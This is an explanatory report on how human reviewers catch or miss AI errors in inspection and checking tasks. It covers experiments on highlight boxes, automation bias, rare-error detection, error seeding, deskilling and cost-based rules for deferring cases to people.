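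Participants saw a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each mould appeared, a message showed whether a simulated AI had judged the chocolate faulty or okay. For half of the experiment, each participant also saw a red box marking the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". Eye trackers recorded where participants looked.

Because the AI was simulated, the researchers could control how often and in what way it failed. Its verdict was right for 80% of moulds. That figure includes the 10% of all moulds where the verdict "faulty" was right but the box surrounded an intact bar instead of the real fault. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, including air bubbles, hairs and scratches. Some were obvious without any searching, so the second used only fractures, the hardest kind to see.

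Overall, the boxes helped a lot. Errors fell from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second, and people also decided faster. The effect depended on what the AI got right:

| Type of mould | Errors without box, experiment 1 | Errors with box, experiment 1 | Errors without box, experiment 2 | Errors with box, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
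| Faulty, box on an intact bar | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Faulty, AI says okay | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Good, AI says okay | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Good, AI says faulty | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. With a correctly placed box, people missed almost no fractures, but a misplaced box led them to miss more than half.

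### What a misplaced box does to an inspector

The extra misses happened because a bad explanation led people to overrule the AI. It had correctly classified the chocolate as faulty, but people looked at the box, saw an intact bar and concluded that the AI was wrong. Too much trust in the AI was not the cause, since blind trust would have given the right answer.

The eye movements support this account. When the box was misplaced, participants in the second experiment spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without a box. They didn't answer significantly faster, because they spent the time they saved examining the intact bar. Most participants did search somewhat, but for widely varying lengths of time.

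Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have realised that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. Or they may have been saving effort, since checking one box is much quicker than checking 81 bars. A factory could warn inspectors about wrong explanations, but they would still be under time pressure.

On moulds that the AI correctly flagged in the second experiment, a well-placed box prevented 31 errors per 100, and a misplaced one added 25. At those rates, the boxes would reduce missed faults overall unless more than about 55% of them were in the wrong place, and inspectors would probably stop using them long before that. The more practical worry is that the system might consistently mark a particular kind of defect in the wrong place. Inspectors would then miss that defect repeatedly, even while average accuracy improved.

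The setting was artificial because two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, the participants were not inspectors, and any visible deviation counted as a fault. Where inspectors must decide whether a mark is bad enough to reject, a box around a harmless mark could well cause more false rejects than it did here.

### Mostly a cure for overruling

Weighting each type of mould by how often it appeared also gives approximate values of *c* and *o* for the chocolate experiment. The table lists them with the values from the other experiments. In each pair of figures, the first is the result without the heatmap or box and the second is the result with it.

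| Task and reviewers | AI accuracy | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct outputs overruled (*o*) | Review helps if AI accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, Siemens workers | 97.5% | 86%, 97% | 6.5%, 1.4% | 93%, 98.6% |
| Circuit boards, online participants | 97.5% | 66%, 79% | 7.1%, 4.8% | 90%, 94% |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 90% | 58%, 51% | 28%, 18% | 68%, 74% |
| Chocolate, experiment 1 | 80% | 84%, 83% | 14%, 7% | 86%, 93% |
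| Chocolate, experiment 2 | 80% | 74%, 71% | 24%, 9% | 76%, 89% |

Marking the suspected defect made people less likely to overrule a correct AI (lower *o*) in every experiment, but it raised *c* only for circuit boards. The drop in *o* was enough to turn a loss into a gain in two of the five rows, the Siemens workers and the second chocolate experiment.

In that chocolate experiment, as at Siemens, people improved on the AI by rejecting fewer good products. People shown boxes found about 83% of the faulty moulds, while the AI alone flagged 85%. But they rejected only about 4% of good moulds, compared with the AI's 30%. Heatmaps may therefore not reduce the number of faulty products that a factory misses.

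### What 68 studies of highlighting found

The wider research on highlighting is less encouraging than the Siemens experiment. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an AI's classification. Of the 47 studies that compared people's performance with and without the maps, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. These figures add up to more than 100% because some studies found different effects in different conditions. They don't measure how large the effects were.

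Müller found that the maps' usefulness depended heavily on the task. They were most useful to people investigating the AI itself, for example to detect a bias in how it classified pictures. Even then they sometimes failed, and in one study they did not always show whether the AI was relying on a picture's content or its caption. They were less useful to people judging the image, as inspectors do, and helped them only when the AI was right, much as they did for the radiologists. Experts classifying medical images or sonar images of mines usually got no benefit.

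The review doesn't contradict the Siemens result, because none of its expert tasks came from a factory. Müller also excluded simulated AI, which rules out the chocolate experiments, and searched the literature before Senoner and colleagues published. Most of the studies in the review used laypeople and everyday pictures, where finding the object is easy and a highlight adds little. A hairline fracture on one of 81 bars is harder to find. Locating the defect is often the hard part of inspection, and Müller notes that highlights can supply exactly what someone needs when the question is where something is.

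Two of the findings suggest other uses for heatmaps in a factory. Engineers could study them before installing a system, to look for signs that it responds to the background instead of the defect. Trainers could use them to teach new inspectors, since people who saw maps as feedback during training were later more accurate at telling similar categories apart. Plain saliency maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, so the heatmap that Siemens tested may not be the best design available.

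### Newer experiments

More recent work adds evidence about speed and background knowledge, but the case that people reviewing an AI's decisions can outperform the AI alone still depends heavily on 26 Siemens workers and five AI mistakes.

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection cell on a working assembly line at Silverline, where a robot scans kitchen hoods and AI looks for defects. The time per quality check fell from 82 to 61 seconds. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often, which the paper treats as a lighter visual workload. The module that detects defects in 2D images was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods.

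The time saved and the drop in glances don't measure how many of those errors the operators caught. Reviewers in the chocolate experiments corrected false alarms better than other kinds of error, so a quick look at each flagged white hood might be enough. But those experiments also showed that people who search less can miss faults the AI has directed them away from. Silverline could check for missed faults by having someone thoroughly inspect a random sample of the hoods that passed.

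*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) studied people looking for visual defects in video games with a newer kind of help, a vision-language model that can describe a problem in words. Testers with AI help were more accurate than those working manually, but wrong descriptions and wrong verdicts from the AI both made them less accurate. Giving testers detailed background knowledge as well reduced some of this harm and produced the best results, while the same knowledge without the AI brought no significant improvement. If this carries over to factories, an inspector should see the relevant standard or a good reference item next to the AI's explanation, as the Siemens workers did.

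## Why do reviewers pass the AI's mistakes, and what helps?

Reviewers pass an AI's mistakes for at least four reasons. They may trust its output too much, their attention may fade during a shift, they may stop expecting errors because errors are rare, and their job may make approving quicker than objecting. Some remedies help reviewers recognise errors, while others only make them object more often, even when the output is right.

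### Ability and readiness to object

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. They look for cues that something is wrong, and they can miss them because of a badly designed interface, too little time or poor training.

The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold and objects to anything above it. As before, let *c* be the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects and *o* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule. Then

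ability: *d′* = z(*c*) − z(*o*)

reluctance to object: *k* = −½ (z(*c*) + z(*o*)).

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Here are three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | *c* | *o* | Ability (*d′*) | Reluctance (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to object | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Reluctant to object | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
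| More able | 80% | 3% | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The first two reviewers are equally able. If the AI is right 90% of the time, review raises accuracy only when *c* is more than 9 times *o*. The ratio of *c* to *o* is 8 for the first reviewer, who therefore lowers accuracy, and 20 for the more reluctant second reviewer, who raises it. A manager who looked only at the share of errors caught would prefer the first reviewer.

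If missed errors are expensive, the preference may reverse. Suppose a share *p* of outputs is wrong, a missed error costs M and a wrong objection costs W. The reviewer should object when the evidence is at least

(1 − *p*)W / (*p*M)

times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. With one error in 100 outputs and equal costs, this is 99, so the evidence has to be very strong. If a missed error costs 99 times as much as a wrong objection, it is 1, and the reviewer should object whenever the evidence points even slightly towards an error. Becoming reluctant when errors are rare is therefore reasonable for paper cups and dangerous for aircraft parts.

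### Do people defer to a machine more than to a colleague?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers can measure it by showing people the same wrong answer and changing only who supposedly produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, and the others saw one with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2. About half the teachers were told that a colleague had suggested the mark, and the rest were told that an algorithm had. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark.

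| Suggested mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the algorithm label increased the distance for harsh marks by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or about 22%. It made no clear difference for lenient marks. If factory inspectors behave the same way, automation bias would lead them to scrap more good parts but not to pass more defective ones, although marking schoolwork is very different from inspecting circuit boards.

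The label accounts for only a small part of the problem. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the harsh mark were still 1.4 points from the fair one, even though they only had to count the correct answers. They seem to have anchored on the suggested 5, whoever supplied it. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the gap may instead reflect the teachers' own views on marking.

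Goulas and colleagues suggest that harsh marking made the algorithm seem competent. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers gave their opinions of the marker after marking the work, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague. The effect of the label appeared among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that training should show them how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The researchers are developing such a course.

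People can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists underweighted its predictions. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, but still adjusted their answers too little in response to its predictions. A reviewer can therefore miss an AI's error because they looked less carefully, even if they don't trust the AI much.

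### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Hiding the AI's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own prevents anchoring and makes the reviewer look at the item properly.

The evidence that reviewers catch more errors when they make their own judgement first is weaker than the reasoning for it. In four of the seven medical studies described earlier, clinicians made the AI's results worse even though they had made their own diagnosis first. Committing to an answer may make people more willing to object without making them better at recognising errors.

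Results from Berger and colleagues' tiebreaker procedure, in which people judged independently of the AI, suggest the same thing. The procedure did better than giving people the AI's advice because it turned fewer correct verdicts into wrong ones, not because it caught more errors.

Judging items before seeing the AI's verdict also loses most of the AI's time savings, because reviewers have to inspect every item in full. It makes most sense for a small number of items where a missed error would be very expensive. A factory could also use it on a random sample to find out how often its reviewers reach a different verdict when they can't see the AI's.

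### Checking an AI's figures in emissions reports

Compliance reviewers often check figures that software has extracted from a document. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online, on this task. Each participant looked at ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a value for a given year and category of emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct.

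The researchers had written the values themselves, so they could control the errors. Some values came from the wrong year or category, some had mistyped digits, and some broke the written rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The experiment varied three things independently, which gave eight groups. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their seven values were wrong.

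| What varied | The two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to object | Mark the value as wrong, or also type the correct one | Typing led to fewer objections, to wrong and correct values alike |
| The AI's first three values | All correct, or all wrong | No clear effect |
| Pay | Fixed, or with a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% | No clear effect |

Beck and colleagues conclude that the extra work of typing a correction discouraged people from engaging with the AI's errors. People who had to type corrections missed more errors, but they also objected to fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The requirement therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to object without much changing their ability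 to tell correct values from errors.

To remove this reluctance, Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge the values and a second group should correct those the first group flags. Objecting would then take no more work than approving. They did not test this, but their results suggest that it would catch more errors and also produce more wrong objections. The extra wrong objections would be worth accepting for a figure in a regulatory filing, but not for one that nobody uses.

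Difficulty mattered far more than any of the three conditions. Participants caught 82% of mistyped digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules to recognise. One correct value looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and just 21% of participants judged it correctly. A bonus or a warning about automation bias wouldn't give reviewers that knowledge, but training might, or the company could choose reviewers who already have it.

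### Should a company hire sceptics?

A week before the experiment, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. People with less favourable views were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than demographics such as age and sex.

However, the sceptics also objected to more of the correct values. Four of the seven values were wrong, so anyone generally ready to object had an advantage. If only three values in 100 had been wrong, the same readiness could have lowered the sceptics' accuracy. The result is a good reason not to leave the checking of an AI entirely to the enthusiasts who installed it, but it does not justify choosing reviewers by their opinions. A company can instead measure *c* and *o* for each reviewer.

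### When the job rewards approval

In the emissions experiment, objecting took only a few more seconds than approving. At work the difference can be much larger. Suppose a reviewer of batch records has an eight-hour shift, approving a record takes one minute, and rejecting one takes 11 minutes because of the paperwork. A reviewer who rejects nothing gets through 480 records, while one who rejects 20 gets through 280. If the company measures records per shift, the second reviewer looks much worse, even if all 20 rejections were right.

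The simplest remedy is to stop counting the time spent on rejections against the reviewer. Giving reviewers more time may also help. In the emissions experiment, people who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors and were more accurate in the statistical model, but they also objected to more correct values. They chose their own pace, so they may have done better because they were more careful people, not because they took more time.

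Some evidence supports rewarding reviewers for catching errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. The bonus in the emissions experiment did not help, but it was small, few people could win it, and it rewarded overall accuracy instead of errors caught. A bonus for every objection would probably make reviews worse by encouraging false objections.

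There is less evidence that giving reviewers the authority to reject items helps, but the reasoning is simple. If a production manager routinely overturns a reviewer's objections to keep a shipment on time, the reviewer has little reason to keep making them. Recording who overturned each objection, and whether the item later proved defective, would show whether this is happening.

### People who make good work worse

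Pushing reviewers to change more of the AI's output can make the final work worse, as an experiment at Yale University illustrates. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. They did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts with suppliers, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had graders score the answers the models gave without human help.

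| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to over 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

People improved the work of the weaker models but made the work of the strongest ones considerably worse. Their final grades were about the same whichever model they had.

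These participants were working with a chatbot rather than reviewing a finished report, and some of the loss may come from asking the model for the wrong thing or using only part of its answer. So the experiment doesn't show how many good passages a reviewer would spoil. It does show that people with access to excellent work don't necessarily recognise it and leave it alone. A reviewer who can only approve or flag a report would have fewer opportunities to do this kind of damage.

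### Errors that hardly ever appear

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested how well people find things that are seldom there. Participants looked for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool.

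Very rare targets can be even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, so the reviewer is likely to catch a smaller share of them, even though review then needs a higher ratio of *c* to *o* to break even.

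Many plausible remedies have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several attempts:

- showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at yet
- showing half of the items at a time
- making people wait before they could answer

None of these removed the effect, and experiments with two searchers gave mixed results. Some misses are only slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people can get into the habit of pressing "nothing there" and press it too soon. An undo button would help with these slips, but not with errors the reviewer never noticed.

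*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that both methods made people less likely to miss rare targets. But employers would find it hard to create intrinsic motivation, and they could hardly keep giving their reviewers false feedback.

### Attention during a shift

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. People missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented the decline. These results are the classic argument for short review blocks and for rotating people between tasks.

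Vigilance experiments like Mackworth's apply better to some reviewers than to others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that such experiments use signals that vanish, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Watching bottles pass on a conveyor belt is much like Mackworth's task, but someone checking batch records can reread a line, so a lapse of a few seconds does less harm.

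Attention can also fail when people search a still picture. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of pictures. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, rarity and poor attention are partly the same problem, and breaks might help with both. These experiments don't show how long a block of document review should be, but a company could find out by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch in each hour of the shift.

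### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded defect is a known error placed among real cases. Airports seed defects with Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. The system tells screeners immediately when they have spotted a fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below the required standard have to take more training.

Seeding may also improve detection directly. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one ordinary picture in ten. When the researchers spread 50 extra pictures with a T among 250 ordinary ones and circled the T after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures. False alarms remained very rare, so the students hadn't simply become more willing to report a T.

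The benefit was narrow, though. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra pictures contained the same letter, students got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra pictures. They did not inspect more items. A company that plants only mistyped digits should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing conclusions that go beyond the evidence. It needs to plant a wide range of errors, preferably copies of mistakes its AI has made.

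There are other reasons for caution. In the first experiment, one picture in six was an extra, which is more than most workplaces could plant. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier research, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised false alarms as well as detections. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

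### What a catch rate can tell you

Seeding has a more certain use, which is measurement. Suppose a company plants 100 errors and its reviewers catch 80. The estimated catch rate is 80%, and its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. Roughly doubling this in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 88%. The table uses the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples.

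| Errors planted | Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Twenty planted errors are too few for a manager to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. Even a reviewer who catches all the errors in a test with 100 could still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors got through. If the same reviewers found 40 real errors and they catch 80% of errors, there were about 50 in total, so they missed about 10. The interval for 100 planted errors gives a range of about 6 to 16 missed errors. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewers caught only half of the real errors, they missed 40.

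A catch rate measures only *c*, so a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. The company should therefore include items it knows are correct and count the objections to those too. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors and objects to 6 of 100 correct items. After a reminder to be careful, the reviewer catches 90 and objects to 14. The catch rate rises, but *d′* is about 2.4 both times, so the reminder has only made the reviewer more willing to object.

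A company that plants errors in a batch has to remove them before the batch ships. It needs to keep a list of them hidden from the reviewers and have someone check that every one is gone.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A reviewer who relies on AI for years may become less able to spot what it misses. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to find adenomas. From then on, the centres used the AI on some dates and not on others.

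The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 doctors. Each doctor had already performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI may not have caused the drop. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, as noting that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have found less because they were busier. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less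 dangerous growths. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

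| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The trial makes a large, general loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one, since its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points. It also had few doctors and used a different measure from the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

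The usual advice is to keep practising without the AI. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. They argue that when a tool takes over part of a task, people may use their attention better elsewhere, and that this is harmless as long as they can still tell when the tool is wrong.

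However, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. If their skill did decline, that much practice did not prevent it. Practice may work better when people find out what they missed, which doctors usually don't after an ordinary colonoscopy. A factory can provide this feedback by hiding the AI's verdicts for an hour, planting some defects, and then showing the inspectors which ones they missed. If it repeats the exercise every few months with defects of similar difficulty, it can also see whether their unaided skill is falling.

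## Which decisions should go to a person?

A case should go to a person when the harm from the mistakes the AI would make alone outweighs the reviewer's time and likely mistakes. Under a deferral rule, the AI passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them. A good rule leaves the AI to decide the cases on which it is most reliable, so reviewers have fewer chances to overrule it wrongly. This may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work.

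### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the classic rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Chow called this "rejecting" a pattern, which does not mean failing a product.

A wrong answer has one cost and declining has another. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the best policy is to decline whenever the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this out for decisions with two possible answers. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, declining costs *c* (less than a half), and an item has probability *p* of being defective. The system should then

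- pass the item if *p* is below *c*
- fail it if *p* is above 1 − *c*
- decline, and so defer to a person, if *p* is in between.

If *c* is 0.2, the system passes items with less than a 20% chance of a defect, fails those with more than an 80% chance and defers the rest to a person. An item fails whether its chance of a defect is 88% or 96%, so the scores need to be accurate only near the two thresholds.

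A company that can't put a figure on its costs can plot an error-reject curve, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes as a common way to show how such a system performs. The curve shows how the error rate on the cases left to the model falls as more cases go to a person.

### A worked example

In this simple form, Chow's rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad and gives every deferral the same cost. Neither is true of most inspection work. Suppose instead that an escape costs 500, a false reject costs 20 and a review costs 1. The reviewer misses 20% of defects and fails 5% of good items. For an item with probability *p* of being defective, the average costs are

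- pass: 500*p*
- reject: 20(1 − *p*)
- review: 1 + 0.2 × 500*p* + 0.05 × 20(1 − *p*) = 2 + 99*p*.

Passing and reviewing cost the same when 500*p* = 2 + 99*p*, so *p* is about 0.5%. Reviewing and rejecting cost the same when 2 + 99*p* = 20(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 15%. The factory should pass items with *p* below 0.5%, review those between 0.5% and 15%, and reject those above 15%.

| Chance of a defect | Pass | Review | Reject | Cheapest |
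|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 20.0 | Pass |
| 1% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 19.8 | Review |
| 4% | 20.0 | 6.0 | 19.2 | Review |
| 10% | 50.0 | 11.9 | 18.0 | Review |
| 30% | 150.0 | 31.7 | 14.0 | Reject |

Scrapping an item without review can cost less than reviewing it, even when the item is 70% likely to be good. Among 100 such items, 30 are defective, and the reviewer would let six of them through, at a cost of 3,000. Scrapping all 100 wastes 70 good items, which cost 1,400.

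The thresholds depend heavily on the reviewer. This table keeps the same costs and changes only the reviewer's error rates.

| Reviewer | Defects missed | Good items failed | Review items between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.2% and 95% |
| The example | 20% | 5% | 0.5% and 15% |
| Weak at detection | 50% | 5% | 0.8% and 6.7% |
| Like See's weapons inspectors | 15% | 35% | 1.9% and 14% |

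*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, notes that many evaluations of deferral assume the reviewer makes no mistakes. In the example, a factory that assumed this would send an item with a 50% chance of a defect to review, at an average cost of 51.5, even though rejecting it would cost only 10. In the case study's simulations, reviewers made mistakes at a known rate. Accounting for that rate in the deferral rule lowered costs but did not make up for a poor reviewer.

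In the same study, the deferral system cost slightly more than full automation when the miss cost was 5 (0.275 compared with 0.268), but 19% less when it was 10 and 78% less when it was 100. At the study's main setting, though, Chow's rule cost less than the new system (0.416 compared with 0.567), so a company should try the simple rule first.

The worked example probably overstates how many defects the reviewer catches. It assumes that the reviewer misses 20% of defects whatever score the AI gave them, but people tend to miss the same defects as the AI. A factory should therefore measure its reviewers' miss rate on the cases it sends them.

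### Learning where the reviewer is stronger

Chow's rule defers a case to the reviewer when the model is unsure, even if the reviewer is worse than the model at that kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer and is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should decide even when it is unsure. Where the doctor is especially good, the model should defer more often than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

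Their method, learning to defer, trains the model on the results of the whole system. The quantity to minimise is the sum, over all training cases, of

(1 − *s*) × (the model's loss) + *s* × (the reviewer's loss),

where *s* is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides, and a loss is a penalty for a wrong or poor prediction. Madras and colleagues prove that if the reviewer's loss is the same for every case, this is equivalent to the older approach of charging a fixed price for each deferral.

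In a hypothetical example, a model is unsure about 100 scratches and 100 solder joints, and would judge 80 of each correctly. The reviewer would judge 95 of the scratches correctly but only 60 of the solder joints.

| Rule | Cases reviewed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 0 | 40 |
| Defer whenever the model is unsure | 200 | 45 |
| Defer only the scratches | 100 | 25 |

Sending every doubtful case to a person is worse than sending none. The rule that accounts for the reviewer's strengths leads to far fewer errors with half the work.

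Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. The method improved accuracy, fairness or both, but these tests don't show how well it would work with real inspectors. To use it, a factory needs records of reviewers' verdicts on items whose true condition it later learned. Madras and colleagues think the records could come from many reviewers, because people tend to make similar mistakes. That would help a factory whose staff change often.

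Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, count this work and a 2020 paper by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag as the foundations of the field. Both train the model and the deferral rule together. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that most such methods consider one model and one person and learn the rule once, from past records, so they won't adjust if the reviewer improves, gets tired or leaves. The paper's method keeps learning which person or model is good at which cases, and limits how much work each receives over time.

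### When the review queue overflows

A deferral rule that ignores staffing can send reviewers more work than they can do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewer time available. If 1,000 items each need a one-minute review and reviewers have 800 minutes, they can cover only 80% of the work. Either some items go without review or each gets a less careful one.

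What happens to the excess matters a great deal. Suppose each of the 1,000 items has a 10% chance of being defective and the costs are the same as before.

| What the factory does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Finds enough staff to review all 1,000 properly | 11,900 |
| Reviews 800 and rejects the other 200 | 13,120 |
| Reviews 800 and passes the other 200 | 19,520 |
| Rushes all 1,000, so reviewers miss 40% of defects | 21,700 |

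The factory should decide in advance what happens to items that nobody has time to review. Rejecting such an item is cheaper than passing it if its chance of a defect is above about 3.8%. Rushing reviews to get through these items is better than rejecting them only if the miss rate stays below about 23%.

The factory must also choose which items to review, and those most likely to be defective are not always the best choice. Review saves about 2 per item at a 1% chance of a defect, 13 at 4% and 6 at 10%, so the items near 4% should come first. At 30%, automatic rejection is cheaper than review.

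Saketos and colleagues also let the threshold change with the backlog. Their model adds the cost of a review to the cost of the delay it is likely to cause for later cases. The system defers only if the expected cost of an AI error is higher than this total. In the worked example, if a long queue raises the total from 1 to 10, the range for review narrows from 0.5–15% to about 2.7–7.6%.

In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions and a small language model, taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts could clear each question before the next one arrived, but it was essential once they were slower. The method does not account for expert errors, so a factory would have to add its reviewers' error rates, as in the worked example.

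### When the scores are wrong

Every threshold so far depends on calibrated scores. If 2% of a group of 1,000 items are defective but the model scores every item at 0.2%, the system passes them all. The 20 missed defects cost 10,000, whereas reviewing the items would have cost about 4,000. If the model instead scores every item at 20%, the system scraps them all and wastes 980 good items, at a cost of 19,600.

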